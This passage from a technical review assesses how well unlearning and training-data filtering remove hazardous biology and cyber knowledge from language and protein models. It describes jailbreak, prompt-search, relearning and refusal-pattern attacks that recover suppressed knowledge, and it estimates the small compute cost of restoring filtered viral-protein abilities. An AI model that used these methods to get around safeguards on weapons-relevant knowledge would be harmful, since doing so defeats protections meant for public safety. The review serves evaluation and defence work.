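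Some of the knowledge had survived. An NPO model reproduced, word for word, a long sentence about how one author's writing drew on his father's artistic skills and his mother's expertise in sociology. An AltPO model correctly named a literary prize that another author had won. The models are unlikely to have guessed these answers, especially the first.

Translation was much less effective than the English attacks. When Gupta and colleagues translated the 40 questions into seven languages and asked them plainly, only 2.95% of 1,116 responses leaked. German had the highest rate, at 10%, while Arabic, Hindi and Japanese had none. They scored these responses by word overlap instead of with the judge model, so the percentages are not comparable with those in the table, and the scoring may miss correct answers in another script.

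Evidence on hazardous subjects is thinner. *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods* (2025) tested unlearned models with reworded WMDP biology questions, examining the models' answers and the probabilities behind them. It found that some of the removal was superficial. After finding that manually written prompts brought unlearned knowledge back, Yuan, Jin and colleagues automated the search for text that does so when added to a question.

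A model's output probabilities can reveal knowledge that its text does not. According to Inc. Russia, a business magazine, Anthropic researchers examined 23 models that had unlearned cyber-security knowledge. In 14 of them, the correct answer was still more probable than the wrong ones for most of the questions the model could answer before unlearning. A service that returns probabilities along with text might therefore expose this knowledge.

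### A method that claims to leak less

In *Forgetting Only What Matters*, Ranjan, Kotevska and Polyzou (2026) try to make unlearning more robust by changing only some of a model's layers. For each layer, they use gradients to compare how strongly its weights affect the loss on the forget set and on the retain set. They then change the layers where the forget-set gradient is large relative to the retain-set gradient, adding more layers only if the model has not forgotten enough.

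A one-billion-parameter Llama model treated in this way leaked 11.6% of the time under four kinds of jailbreak prompt. It leaked 8.7% of the time on ordinary questions, so the jailbreaks added only about three percentage points. Under the same jailbreaks, the rate was 16.5% for SURE+NPO, a version of NPO designed to survive quantization, and 19.8% for LUNAR, which steers activations towards those of a model without the relevant knowledge.

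This is an improvement over the other methods tested, but it does not show that the new method would withstand Gupta and colleagues' attacks. Ranjan and colleagues used a fixed set of prompts and counted a leak when the response shared enough wording with the correct answer, whereas Gupta and colleagues' attacker kept rewriting prompts that failed. NPO, which appears in both studies, had a leakage rate of 28.4% in one and 72.8% in the other. Model size, the questions and details of the unlearning could account for some of this difference, but leakage rates clearly mean little outside the study that produced them. Ranjan and colleagues do not claim that their method guarantees erasure.

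### Recovering the forgotten questions

A model can reveal what its developer wanted it to forget even if it never gives a forgotten answer. *Extracting Forgotten Prompts from Targeted Unlearned Models* (Au, Kurmanji and colleagues, 2026) studies unlearning methods that make a model refuse questions about the forget set. The attack uses only the model's text output. It starts with questions the model is still supposed to answer, asks variations on them, and tracks which subjects the model refuses unusually often.

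Across three models, three unlearning methods and three datasets, when there was only one forgotten person or relationship to find, the attack identified it every time. It also reconstructed 86% to 95% of the forgotten questions, depending on the dataset. On TOFU this took 5,000 queries, out of about 804,000 possible combinations of subject and question. Between a third and two fifths of the reconstructed questions had never been in the forget set, so an attacker would get many false leads.

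The attack recovered questions even when models hid the answers. On one dataset, models unlearned with NPO gave responses that shared no words with the forgotten answers, yet the attack reconstructed 96.1% of the questions. Au and colleagues call this target leakage, as opposed to content leakage, in which the model reveals the answer itself. Target leakage can be just as harmful to privacy. If a medical assistant answers ordinary questions about a patient but refuses to discuss HIV treatment, the refusal suggests a diagnosis.

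Target leakage is less of a problem for weapons knowledge, because a developer who removes hazardous virology will often say so publicly. It could still matter if refusals show which particular topics experts consider dangerous. The attack needs ordinary questions that mention the forgotten subject, and it may not work on methods that leave no recognisable pattern of refusals. When a model had forgotten two people, the attack always ranked them above everyone else but sometimes miscounted how many had been forgotten.

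### Supplying the missing knowledge

In *UnUnlearning*, Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024) argue, without experiments, that even perfect unlearning cannot stop a model from helping with a forbidden task. They start from the premise that a developer in this setting wants a model that cannot do some task, whatever documents it learned from.

Their first premise is that people build dangerous concepts out of harmless ones. In their example, a cat is something with ears, eyes and a tail, a tiger is a big striped cat, and a zebra is big, striped and gallops. A developer can delete the model's concept of a tiger, but must keep "big" and "striped" so that the model still understands zebras.

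The second premise is that language models can use information they first meet in a prompt. A user can therefore define a tiger as a big striped cat, without using the word, and the model can then reason about tigers. If $M$ is the original model, $\hat{M}$ the unlearned one and $\hat{X}$ a set of questions on the forbidden subject, the claim is that

$$M(\hat{X}) \approx \hat{M}(\text{prompt} + \hat{X})$$

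so that, with the right text in front of the questions, the unlearned model answers much as the original did.

The third premise is that no unlearning method can do better than a model that never saw the material. Such a model could still learn what a tiger is from the prompt, so better unlearning would not prevent this. Shumailov and colleagues conclude that developers also need to filter a model's inputs and outputs, although they expect filters to be imperfect too. A user can split a forbidden request into harmless-looking parts, and a refusal can show a malicious user which chemical recipes are worth pursuing.

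The third premise holds if unlearning means matching a retrained model, but not if it means denying a capability. A model that never trained on virology would read a virology paper in its prompt normally. RMU and circuit breaking train a model to process hazardous text abnormally, which should include text the user supplies. In principle, such a model could resist supplied text better than one that never learned the subject. But this protection would be suppression, and would last only until someone found a way around it.

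The second premise is a matter of degree, because the amount of text a user must supply depends on how much the model is missing. One sentence is enough for tigers because the model already has everything except the definition. The same is true of Shumailov and colleagues' other example, a model that knows the relevant chemistry but not the word "bomb". If the model lacks a handful of facts, the user has to work out which ones are missing and find them. If it lacks most of a field, the user may need to supply many books, and the model would have to learn the subject from the prompt. Shumailov and colleagues accept that models cannot perfectly solve every task from a description.

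Damage to neighbouring subjects can also make removed knowledge harder to recover. RMU's effect on ordinary virology hurt honest users, but it also meant that an attacker had to supply more of the background. Developers would prefer narrow unlearning, which leaves that background in place and is therefore the easiest to undo with a prompt.

The model can still help someone who already has the missing text by explaining a difficult passage, combining several sources or helping work out why an experiment failed. But the user would have to know which facts to look for, and that is probably where a beginner most needs help. The argument therefore applies more to users with some expertise than to those who know little. Open-book tests, which give the missing text to models that never trained on it, can measure how much help remains.

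Web search complicates this, because the user no longer has to find the text. If a model can look up public papers, removing their contents from its weights achieves much less. Unlearning would then protect mainly information that is rare or hard to find.

### What this means for closed-weight services

Users of a closed-weight service can try both kinds of prompt, but only the findings on drawing out knowledge are evidence against unlearning specifically. Li and colleagues designed RMU for such services, and it fails there if ordinary prompts can draw the knowledge out. These findings matter less for open-weight models, because an attacker with the weights can fine-tune them, and in earlier tampering experiments fine-tuning generally recovered at least as much knowledge as prompting.

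Supplied text is a problem for closed-weight services too, but it affects models trained on filtered data as well as unlearned ones, so it gives little reason to prefer filtering over unlearning. The provider's main protection is to screen and monitor what users send and receive.

It is still unclear how badly prompts would undermine unlearning in a commercial service. Gupta and colleagues tested their attacks on two fictitious authors and a three-billion-parameter model, with no comparison model that had never been trained on those authors. The surviving passages show that a high Forget Quality score does not establish removal, but they are not enough to estimate how much hazardous virology an outsider could extract from a much larger model.

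## Telling hidden knowledge from newly learned knowledge

Fine-tuning can teach a model new answers as well as uncover hidden ones. Relearning therefore counts against an unlearning method only if the model recovers facts that the relearning data did not contain, or recovers facts faster than a model that never knew them. Showing either requires a control. Hu and colleagues ran a few such controls on harmless material, but a general test needs facts that the experimenter has chosen for the purpose.

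### Holding back some of the facts

Deeb and Roger start from a strict definition of removal. Take the question of whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948 or 1949. If unlearning has really removed the answer (1948), the model's weights should look the same as they would in a world where the answer was 1949, apart from the randomness of training. Let $Y$ be the answer, $\theta$ the weights after training and $U$ the unlearning procedure. The condition is

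$$I(U(\theta), Y) = 0$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the amount that someone could learn about $Y$ by inspecting the weights. The definition only works for answers that nobody could guess from general knowledge, which is why the example uses two neighbouring years.

Nobody can calculate this quantity for a model with billions of weights, so Deeb and Roger estimate it with an attack. They collect facts that reveal almost nothing about one another and split them at random into a training part, $T$, and a held-out part, $V$. They make the model unlearn both parts, fine-tune it on $T$ alone, and test it on $V$. Since the same procedure hid both parts, training the model to state the facts in $T$ may also undo the hiding of $V$. But $T$ does not contain the answers to $V$, so if the model now scores well on $V$, the knowledge must have come from its weights. They report the result as

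$$\text{recovery rate} = \frac{\text{accuracy on } V \text{ of the unlearned model after training on } T}{\text{accuracy on } V \text{ of the original model after training on } T}$$

The original model gets the same fine-tuning, so practice with the question format should help both models.

One of their datasets contains the facts that Juan Carlos I became King of Spain in 1975 and that the arcade game Pac-Man came out in 1980. Suppose the first is in $T$ and the second in $V$. Learning the first fact does not help a model infer the second. Now suppose, with invented numbers, that $V$ has 100 four-option questions. The original model answers 80 correctly after training on $T$. The unlearned model answers 30 correctly before the attack and 72 after it, so the recovery rate is 72/80, or 90%. A model that had lost the facts would guess about 25 correctly, for a recovery rate of 31%, so a rate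 of around 30% can mean that the unlearning method succeeded completely.

Deeb and Roger used four datasets, each with 628 facts in $T$ and 157 in $V$:

| Dataset | Contents | When the model learned the facts |
|---|---|---|
| Years | Events of the twentieth century and their dates | Pretraining |
| MMLU | Exam questions, grouped into subjects with little in common | Pretraining |
| WMDP-Deduped | WMDP questions on biology and cyber security, without near-duplicates | Pretraining |
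| Random Birthdays | Invented names with random years of birth | Fine-tuning just before unlearning |

Many of the WMDP questions rely on the same piece of information, so the set had to be filtered heavily. An automatic filter kept only 785 of the 3,260 questions, and many of those it removed were probably fine.

The researchers applied three unlearning methods to Llama 3 8B: gradient ascent with a retain term, RMU, and training on sentences that stated wrong answers. Unlearning used plain sentences, while the attack and the test used multiple-choice questions. They set the strength of each method so that accuracy on retained material fell by no more than 5%.

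On all three datasets of pretrained facts, the recovery rate was at least 88% for every method. In one series of runs on Years, the strength of RMU was increased until accuracy on retained material had dropped to 25%, and the attack still recovered most of the dates. The need to preserve general ability therefore does not explain why these methods failed to remove the facts.

Random Birthdays gave a different result. RMU again had a high recovery rate, but the other two methods stayed below 35%, close to what a model with no knowledge of the birthdays would get. As a control, Deeb and Roger took a model that had never seen any of the birthdays and trained it on $T$. It reached at most 31.2% on $V$, slightly above guessing, probably in part because they reported the best of many attack settings. The control confirms that knowing some of the birthdays hardly helps with the others.

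This suggests that facts learned in a short round of fine-tuning are easier to remove than facts learned in pretraining, although one dataset isn't enough to establish this. If it holds generally, tests built on fine-tuned facts, such as TOFU, overstate how robust unlearning would be for real virology knowledge.

Small flaws in the data can change the conclusion. The first version of Random Birthdays accidentally listed a few names twice with different birth years, and with that version the attack recovered the information. Deeb and Roger found the mistake after a reviewer asked about duplicate names. Once they replaced the duplicates, the attack could no longer recover most of the birthdays after gradient ascent or training on wrong answers.

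They also checked that the attack could recover knowledge that was certainly still in the model. They taught a model the birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, then unlearned them by changing only the second half, so the first half still held everything it had learned. After unlearning, the model answered correctly for 35% of the unlearned birthdays and 82% of other birthdays meant to be kept. Training on $T$ quickly raised accuracy on the unlearned birthdays to 83%. The attack also worked against RepNoise, a method designed to make hostile fine-tuning harder, though this took a longer search for good settings.

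A high recovery rate is strong evidence of hidden knowledge, but a low one does not prove removal. Deeb and Roger think a method that hid each fact in a separate part of the network might pass their test without removing any facts. The test also requires independent facts, and they see no easy way to divide a skill such as coding into independent parts. This is a serious limitation for weapons knowledge, because troubleshooting a failed experiment is closer to a skill than to a list of facts.

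Later researchers have used the same test but have not always measured recovery the same way. *Beyond Superficial Forgetting* (2025) defines recovery as accuracy after the attack minus accuracy before it, so the invented model above would score 42 points instead of 90%. Both measures are valid, but readers cannot compare them directly. The gain in accuracy also depends on how far unlearning lowered it. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) therefore compares two methods at points in training where the unlearned models have nearly the same accuracy on the forget set.

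### Comparing with a model that never saw the data

Even if the relearning data contain some of the answers, the experimenter can compare how quickly the unlearned model and a model that never saw the forget set learn from them. The second model provides a baseline for how much an attacker can teach a model with no prior knowledge of the forget set. If the unlearned model learns faster than this baseline, that is a sign that some of the knowledge remained after unlearning.

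Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues used this control in *From Dormant to Deleted*, on image classifiers small enough to retrain from scratch. Their main experiment used CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes, as the training data and 500 unusual pictures of aeroplanes from it as the forget set. After unlearning, the models recognised about half of these pictures. The researchers then fine-tuned the models on the retain set alone, which contained none of the forgotten pictures. With several unlearning methods, including a version of circuit breaking, accuracy on the forgotten pictures rose to nearly 100%. The classifier retrained without those pictures stayed at about 50% after the same fine-tuning.

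The retrained classifier rules out the possibility that the models learned to recognise unusual aeroplanes from the retain set. It also provides a precise standard for resisting relearning: after the same attack, the unlearned model should do no better on the forget set than the retrained model. This comparison matters when the attacker has some of the forgotten data. When Siddiqui and colleagues added up to 100 forgotten aeroplanes to the fine-tuning data, the retrained classifier also got better at recognising the rest. Without the control, they could have mistaken that ordinary learning for recovery.

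The choice of pictures also mattered. Any classifier that has seen enough aeroplanes will recognise a typical one, so the retrained model already classifies typical pictures correctly before the attack, which leaves nothing to measure. The same problem probably affects biology questions. A question that a good student could answer from general principles is a poor test of whether unlearning worked.

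*When Forgotten Facts Return* (2026) turns the comparison into a number. It concerns knowledge graphs, which are databases of linked facts, but the formula works for any model. If $A_U$ is the unlearned model's score on the forgotten facts and $A_R$ is the retrained model's score, then

$$\text{leakage} = \left(A_U^{\text{after}} - A_U^{\text{before}}\right) - \left(A_R^{\text{after}} - A_R^{\text{before}}\right)$$

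If an attack raises the unlearned model from 30 to 70 and the retrained model from 30 to 45, the leakage is 25 points, and the other 15 points are ordinary learning.

Yang and Yeung (2026), in *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration*, made this comparison for language models. They taught invented facts to nine models with fewer than two billion parameters, and trained a matching reference for each on the same stream of text without the facts to be forgotten. Some unlearned models closely matched their references on the wordings used in training but still retained the facts. On new paraphrases, their prediction loss was on average 2.82 nats lower than for facts they had never learned, roughly a 17-fold difference in probability.

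They also found that a single retrained model is an imperfect reference. Two references built the same way could differ by up to 0.93 nats on nine facts out of ten, and by more on the rest. A small difference between an unlearned model and one reference may therefore be no more than the usual variation between references.

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) provides the nearest thing to a retrained reference for hazardous knowledge. The researchers pretrained 6.9-billion-parameter models with and without text related to biological threats. The filtered models scored lower on WMDP biology, but perhaps only because the filter had also removed practice with multiple-choice questions. To check, the researchers fine-tuned a filtered and an unfiltered model on almost 99,000 multiple-choice examples screened to exclude hazardous biology. Both improved by only about two percentage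 points on the cleaned WMDP questions described below, and the gap remained, so lack of knowledge is the more likely explanation.

### Test questions that reward guessing

A well-controlled experiment can still mislead if the test measures something other than knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer on WMDP biology gives 46% accuracy, compared with 25% for random guessing. Three language models scored between 50% and 55% when shown the four options without the question.

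Higher scores after a relearning attack are especially hard to interpret when the attack uses multiple-choice questions, because fine-tuning could teach the model to favour long answers. That could raise its score by some 20 points without restoring any knowledge of biology. This effect could have inflated Deeb and Roger's result on WMDP-Deduped. However, they found the same high recovery on Years, where favouring long answers can't help because every option is a four-digit year.

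O'Brien and colleagues responded with two cleaner sets of questions. For the first, they removed the 405 questions that all three models had answered correctly from the options alone, which left 868. For the second, they used a cloze format, which doesn't show the model the options side by side. They instead measured the probability the model assigned to each answer as a continuation of the question, correcting for length. They left out 197 questions that made no sense without the options, so this set has 1,076.

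The effect on measured knowledge was large. These are accuracies in per cent for the unfiltered model and two filtered ones:

| Model | All 1,273 questions | 405 questions answerable from the options | 868 remaining questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 52.8 | 73.3 | 43.2 |
| Strong filter | 39.9 | 49.1 | 34.7 |
| Weak filter | 41.2 | 56.8 | 33.9 |

The filtered models seem to have kept a fair amount of hazardous knowledge when tested on the full set, but much less when tested on the cleaner questions. The table also suggests that some of the 405 removed questions do test knowledge. Filtering lowered accuracy on the removed questions by 17 to 24 points, against about 9 points on the rest. If tricks such as choosing the longest answer were all it took to answer them, the filtered models should have done nearly as well as the unfiltered one. A model that knows virology can probably answer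 some of them without reading the question, by spotting the only true statement among four.

Other benchmarks have similar faults. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, by Zhili Feng, Yixuan Even Xu and colleagues, includes a test with Phi-1.5, which was released before TOFU existed. They turned TOFU into multiple-choice questions and fine-tuned the model on 100, 200 or 500 of them. The model's accuracy on held-out questions rose significantly, even though it had never seen the biographies, and facts about one invented author should not help it answer questions about another. Without this control, an experimenter who ran the same attack on an unlearned model would have reported the increase as recovered knowledge.

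Feng and colleagues raise the same doubt about prompts produced by automated search. Łucki and colleagues found a string of 100 tokens that brought an unlearned model's accuracy on WMDP biology to nearly 55%. Such a string can carry about 1,500 bits of information, and 55% of the answers amount to about 1,430 bits, so in principle the string could contain those answers. That calculation is weak evidence by itself, because the search used fewer than ten questions and had no access to the other answers.

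Their experiment is more convincing. They trained a copy of a small Llama model on the test questions, searched for a string that worked on this copy, and put that string before the questions given to the original model. The original's accuracy rose from 39.9% to 53.8%, although it had not undergone any unlearning. An increase of this size can therefore occur without any hidden knowledge.

Accuracy also depends on how the experimenter reads off the model's answer. In one test of the search attack, Feng and colleagues measured 53.9% accuracy when they took the option letter the model gave the highest probability, but 26.3% when the model had to write the answer. They also found that after fine-tuning, scores based on letters recovered but scores based on the text of the answers often did not, especially for NPO. A recovered multiple-choice score therefore needs support from another format.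 At least some earlier results still hold, because Hu and colleagues restored written answers after NPO.

### Damaged models and empty recoveries

A model can also fail a test because unlearning has broken it. Ataee and Triantafillou's ruined models looked robust for this reason, regaining almost nothing under attack. In their tests on Llama-3.1-8B, even RMU, which preserved performance on general text, multiplied perplexity by around 10,000 on hazardous text and around 100 on harmless text from the same fields. A model never trained on virology would find a virology paper hard to predict, but it would still recognise English. Such extreme scores point to disruption beyond a lack of knowledge, and they cannot show whether the hazardous knowledge is gone.

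Fine-tuning a broken model can restore both its general abilities and its test score. One experimenter fine-tuned six unlearned copies of Llama-3-8B-Instruct on school mathematics problems, which contain no biology. The copy unlearned with gradient ascent and a retain term rose from 26.4% to 54.1% on WMDP biology, but its MMLU score rose even more, from 24.9% to 54.7%, so most of the biology gain could come from recovered general abilities. The RMU copy rose from 28.1% to 69.5% on WMDP biology while its MMLU score fell slightly, which is much better evidence that its knowledge of biology had been hidden.

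The same experimenter then read what the models wrote. One attack removed a direction from the activations of two unlearned copies, one made with RMU and the other with a variant of it. After the attack, only 40% to 47% of the newly correct answers came with reasoning that supported them. In the rest, the explanation contradicted the chosen answer, was unrelated to it, or made no sense.

That share somewhat understates the recovery. Even on questions that the same two copies answered correctly both before and after the attack, the reasoning was sound only 60% to 63% of the time. Much of the confusion therefore came from the damaged models rather than from false recovery. The samples were small, and the figures are for changes to activations, though a smaller check after fine-tuning showed a similar pattern.

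### What a convincing relearning result must include

- The relearning data should not contain the tested answers. The experimenter should confirm this by giving the same data to a model that never learned the subject. If some overlap is unavoidable, only recovery beyond that model's own improvement should count.
- The knowledge should come from pretraining, at least in some of the tests, because facts added by a short fine-tuning run may be easier to remove.
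- The report should give general ability before and after the attack, so that readers can separate recovered knowledge from a repaired model.
- The answers should hold up in more than one format, including written answers, and for hazardous subjects someone with expertise should check a sample of them.
- A comparison between unlearning methods should start from similar accuracy on the forget set and give the attacker the same chance to search for good settings.
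- If the attack fails, the experimenter should show that it succeeds on a model with deliberately hidden knowledge, as Deeb and Roger did with their half-frozen one.

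## Keeping hazardous text out of the training data

Developers who filter pretraining data hope to leave no hidden knowledge for an attacker to recover. The method's value depends on how much the attacker then has to teach the model, and on how much useful science the filter removes along with the hazardous text.

### A keyword list and a classifier

A training set contains hundreds of millions of documents, and running a capable model on all of them would take too much computation. O'Brien and colleagues therefore began with a keyword search. They used a language model to extract key terms from the 24,453 documents in WMDP's biology forget set, then searched every training document for those terms. About 92% of documents contained too few of them to be flagged and went straight into the training data. A small classifier, fine-tuned on 198,184 labelled documents, then identified which of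 the flagged documents really dealt with the hazardous subject. The classifier used 0.83% as much computation as training the model, and the whole filtering run took about a day and a half on 80 Nvidia H100 AI chips.

The "strong" filter skipped the classifier and removed everything the keyword search flagged, which was 8.42% of documents in the main stage of pretraining and 9.36% in annealing, a shorter final stage on higher-quality text. The "weak" filter was identical in the main stage but used the classifier during annealing, where it kept nearly half of the flagged documents and removed only 4.96% of all documents. The weakly filtered model still scored no higher than the strongly filtered one on the cleaned WMDP questions, so the keyword list was probably discarding a good deal of harmless science without making the model safer.

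Each model had 6.9 billion parameters and was trained on 550 billion tokens. The filtered models matched the unfiltered one on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading comprehension. But the general-knowledge test left out biology, and a separate biology test covered only high-school and college material. O'Brien and colleagues excluded virology from both tests because it overlaps so much with WMDP. Excluding it makes sense for measuring damage to unrelated subjects, but the results don't show how much ordinary virology the filtered models failed to learn.

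### Attacks on the filtered models

In the main attack, O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the models on the WMDP biology documents for up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. This favoured the attacker, because the filter's keywords came from the same documents, which therefore closely matched the text removed from the training data. The filtered models resisted the attack better than models protected by circuit breaking, including a version with extra training against disturbed activations. O'Brien and colleagues report a more than tenfold improvement over earlier safeguards of this kind, which had failed within several hundred steps at most.

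O'Brien and colleagues call the filtered models resistant up to 10,000 steps, while *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) cites the same experiment as showing that up to 10,000 steps are needed to recover the lost performance. Either way, the protection is limited, since the 305 million tokens involved are less than 0.06% of the models' training data. O'Brien and colleagues accept that anyone able to run a hundred steps could probably run several thousand, and they expect good training data to be harder for an attacker to get than computing time.

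The contrast was sharper when they fine-tuned the models on ordinary Wikipedia text. Circuit breaking quickly stopped working, while the filtered models' scores on hazardous biology did not change. This is better evidence than the 10,000-step result that the filtered models lack the knowledge, because Wikipedia text should teach a model very little about the questions in WMDP. The result also matters to developers whose customers fine-tune models for ordinary work, since that fine-tuning could remove a safeguard by accident.

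Filtering was only about as good as circuit breaking against attacks that don't change the weights. Circuit breaking did slightly better on multiple-choice questions and filtering slightly better on cloze questions, which don't show the answer options. One attack on the activations raised the filtered models' multiple-choice scores surprisingly far but barely raised their cloze scores. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the models learned tricks for answering multiple-choice tests, which would fit the problems with WMDP described earlier.

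The filtered models offered little protection when someone supplied the missing information. O'Brien and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 questions from the abstracts of 1,000 biology papers. They tested models on the questions alone (closed-book) and with the abstracts, which contained the answers (open-book). The filtered models performed well on the open-book questions, as Shumailov and colleagues had predicted for any model that merely lacks the knowledge.

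Adding circuit breaking to the filtered models largely stopped this. The models tended not to answer correctly even when the prompt contained the answer, as the design of circuit breaking would suggest. The two safeguards therefore complement each other in a closed-weight service, where a user can paste in a paper but may be unable to fine-tune. An attacker with the weights can do both, and when O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the models and also supplied the abstract, no defence held, not even filtering combined with circuit breaking.

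The weakness on open-book questions could be useful to some providers. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a closed-weight service could connect a filtered model to a library of dual-use papers only when a trusted user is asking. This would give legitimate researchers access to much of the missing knowledge without requiring a second model.

The researchers also tried teaching the models false biology, reasoning that false beliefs might be harder to correct than missing knowledge would be to fill in. They had Claude rewrite the WMDP documents, once with subtle errors and once with drastic changes, and mixed the results into the annealing data. This gave no convincing improvement over filtering alone. Fine-tuning on the false documents often raised the filtered models' scores, perhaps because even wrong text about biology helped them guess.

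### Filtering words instead of documents

Filtering whole documents is imprecise. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tried to keep medical knowledge out of models while preserving knowledge of related subjects such as biology. They chose medicine as a stand-in because their models were too small to show dangerous capabilities. Only about 23% of the documents in their web text had no medical tokens. When a document-level classifier marked a document as medical, only half of its tokens were medical. Removing whole documents therefore discards harmless text and still leaves medical passages in the rest.

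Their alternative acts on single tokens in one of two ways. Loss masking leaves a medical token in the text but does not train the model to predict it. Removal also replaces the token with a blank marker, which keeps it out of the model's input. To find the medical tokens, Rathi and Radford used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's activations into separate features, some of which respond to medical text. They used the resulting labels to train a classifier that takes less compute to run, then ran it over the training data.

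Token filtering reduced medical ability as much as document filtering did, but did less damage to ability in biology. At 1.8 billion parameters, the largest size tested, the filtered models scored around chance on two medical exams, and their written answers were often fluent but nonsensical. When asked how adults usually get botulism, the model trained with loss masking named bullying, peer pressure and social media as causes.

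The most striking number in the study is a 7,000-fold "compute slowdown" on medical text. Let $C$ be the computation spent on training the filtered model, and $C_b$ the computation at which an unfiltered model predicts medical text equally badly. Then

$$\text{slowdown} = \frac{C}{C_b}$$

The largest model trained with token removal predicted medical text no better than an unfiltered model trained with less than one seven-thousandth of the computation. With document filtering, the equivalent unfiltered model used about one-thirtieth of the computation.

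The ratio is so large partly because loss falls slowly as computation grows. If loss is proportional to $C^{-\alpha}$, then at equal computation the filtered model's loss is $\text{slowdown}^{\alpha}$ times the unfiltered model's. With $\alpha = 0.05$, a value chosen only for illustration, a 7,000-fold slowdown raises the loss by about 56%, and a 30-fold slowdown raises it by about 19%. Token removal is still clearly better, but by much less than a comparison of the slowdowns would imply.

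The exact figure may also depend on an extrapolation. Rathi and Radford trained models from 61 million parameters upwards and increased the amount of text in proportion to model size, so training the smallest model took roughly 1/900 of the computation used for the largest. If the unfiltered series started at that size, a model trained with 1/7,000 of the largest model's computation would fall below the series' range.

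To measure how hard the filter is to undo, which the slowdown does not show, Rathi and Radford fine-tuned the models on medical papers until each predicted medical text as well as the unfiltered model did. At 1.8 billion parameters, a model unlearned with RMU needed the fewest tokens of fine-tuning. Models trained with document filtering needed 1.5 times as many, those with loss masking 3 times, and those with token removal 13 times.

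Rathi and Radford's figure for document filtering is hard to reconcile with the tenfold advantage O'Brien and colleagues reported, since both studies filtered whole documents. But the tests differed. O'Brien and colleagues compared filtering with circuit breaking, used larger models and measured answers to questions. They also preferred to remove too much text, whereas Rathi and Radford set their classifier to balance missed text against false alarms. Document filtering beat the post-training safeguard in both studies, but a funder should not count on a tenfold margin from every filter.

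RMU had the larger effect before the attack. The RMU model's loss on medical text started about three times as high as that of the model trained with token removal, then dropped steeply within a few steps. The filtered models improved gradually, as one would expect if fine-tuning was uncovering knowledge that RMU had hidden but had to teach the filtered models medicine.

Anthropic had published its own filtering study in August 2025, *Enhancing Model Safety Through Pretraining Data Filtering*, in which Chen, Tucker and colleagues trained classifiers to find documents with harmful content. According to Rathi and Radford, that study and O'Brien and colleagues' work both show that good document filtering strongly suppresses capabilities related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The Anthropic study is thus closer to the real concern than a medical proxy is, though Rathi,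 one of the two people describing its results here, is affiliated with Anthropic.

### Filtering viruses out of biological models

Some models read biological sequences rather than human language. They are usually small and open-weight, and developers typically safeguard them by filtering the training data. The developers of Evo 2, a model of genomes, left out viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals, plants and fungi. In *Open-Weight Genome Language Model Safeguards*, Black, Hanke and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Evo 2 on excluded viral genomes and improved some of its dual-use capabilities. But Maiwald and colleagues point out that nobody knows how well Evo 2 would have performed without the filter, so we can't tell from this result what share of the lost ability came back.

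In October 2026, Maiwald and colleagues at Oxford, the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere made the missing comparison using ESM-2, a family of protein models that learn by filling in hidden amino acids, the units of a protein. They trained models of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, on all the data and on filtered versions. The strictest filter removed all viral proteins and their close relatives (4.8% of the sequences). Another removed only the viral proteins (0.9%), and the narrowest removed only those from families of viruses that infect humans (0.1%).

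The filter's effect grew with model size. When the unfiltered model was scaled from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, its predictions of how mutations affect viral proteins improved by 0.196, measured as a rank correlation with laboratory results. The model trained without viral proteins improved by only 0.071. On non-viral proteins, the two improved almost equally. Rathi and Radford had also found that filtering affects larger models more. In both cases, this is probably because larger models learn more from their training data and so lose more when some of it is missing.

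The effect of filtering varied widely between viruses. At 3 billion parameters, the researchers could be confident that filtering had made mutation predictions less accurate for only one family, the retroviruses, which include HIV. For the influenza family, the change was close to zero. The unfiltered models had been best at retroviruses, so they had more accuracy to lose. A filter cannot remove an ability that the model would barely have had anyway, so a small average effect on a weak model is little evidence of how filtering would affect a stronger one.

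Fine-tuning on the withheld viral proteins restored almost all of the lost performance. The table shows the compute needed to recover the ability to fill in hidden amino acids, using the group of viral proteins that took longest at the 650-million-parameter size. An exaFLOP is $10^{18}$ arithmetic operations, and the token figures are rough conversions from the compute figures.

| Parameters | Compute to recover (exaFLOPs) | Fine-tuning tokens (millions, approximate) |
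|---|---|---|
| 35 million | under 0.04 | under 130 |
| 150 million | 0.29–0.44 | 260–390 |
| 650 million | 4.1–4.6 | 920–1,050 |
| 3 billion | 14–24 | 790–1,310 |

At the largest size, that is 12 to 20 hours on one H100, or $47 to $79 at $4 an hour. The estimate excludes the work of finding and preparing data, but most of the relevant protein sequences are public. Recovery slightly worsened the model's predictions for non-viral proteins, but by far less than it improved those for viral proteins.

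Even training on permitted data undid part of the filter's effect. When Maiwald and colleagues fine-tuned the filtered 3-billion-parameter model on laboratory measurements of non-viral proteins, it closed 63% of its original gap in predicting viral mutations. The same training also improved the unfiltered model, which stayed ahead. O'Brien and colleagues' test with Wikipedia text left the filter's effect intact, but that text had little to do with the filtered subject, whereas non-viral proteins share much of their chemistry with viral ones.

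Maiwald and colleagues report that the results of their protein study contradict Rathi and Radford's on how recovery scales with model size. Rathi and Radford found that larger models needed a smaller share of their original training computation to recover, but in the protein study, larger models needed a larger share of training tokens.

The difference may come mostly from the training budgets. Rathi and Radford gave larger models more text, with the largest reading about 30 times as much as the smallest, so the share needed for recovery could fall even if the number of tokens rose. Maiwald and colleagues trained every model on the same 315 billion tokens, so any increase in the number of tokens needed also increased the share. From 150 to 650 million parameters, the number of tokens needed grew by a factor of two to four, while model size grew by a factor of slightly more than four. If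 the training text had grown in proportion to the model, as in Rathi and Radford's study, the share would have stayed about level or fallen.

The increase in tokens is also uncertain for the largest model. The researchers tested it at only four points during fine-tuning, and its range in the table overlaps with the range for the 650-million-parameter model. It clearly needed more total compute, because each token takes about four times as much compute to process. The two studies are therefore compatible with recovery needing more total compute as models grow, but still only a tiny fraction of the compute used in the original training.

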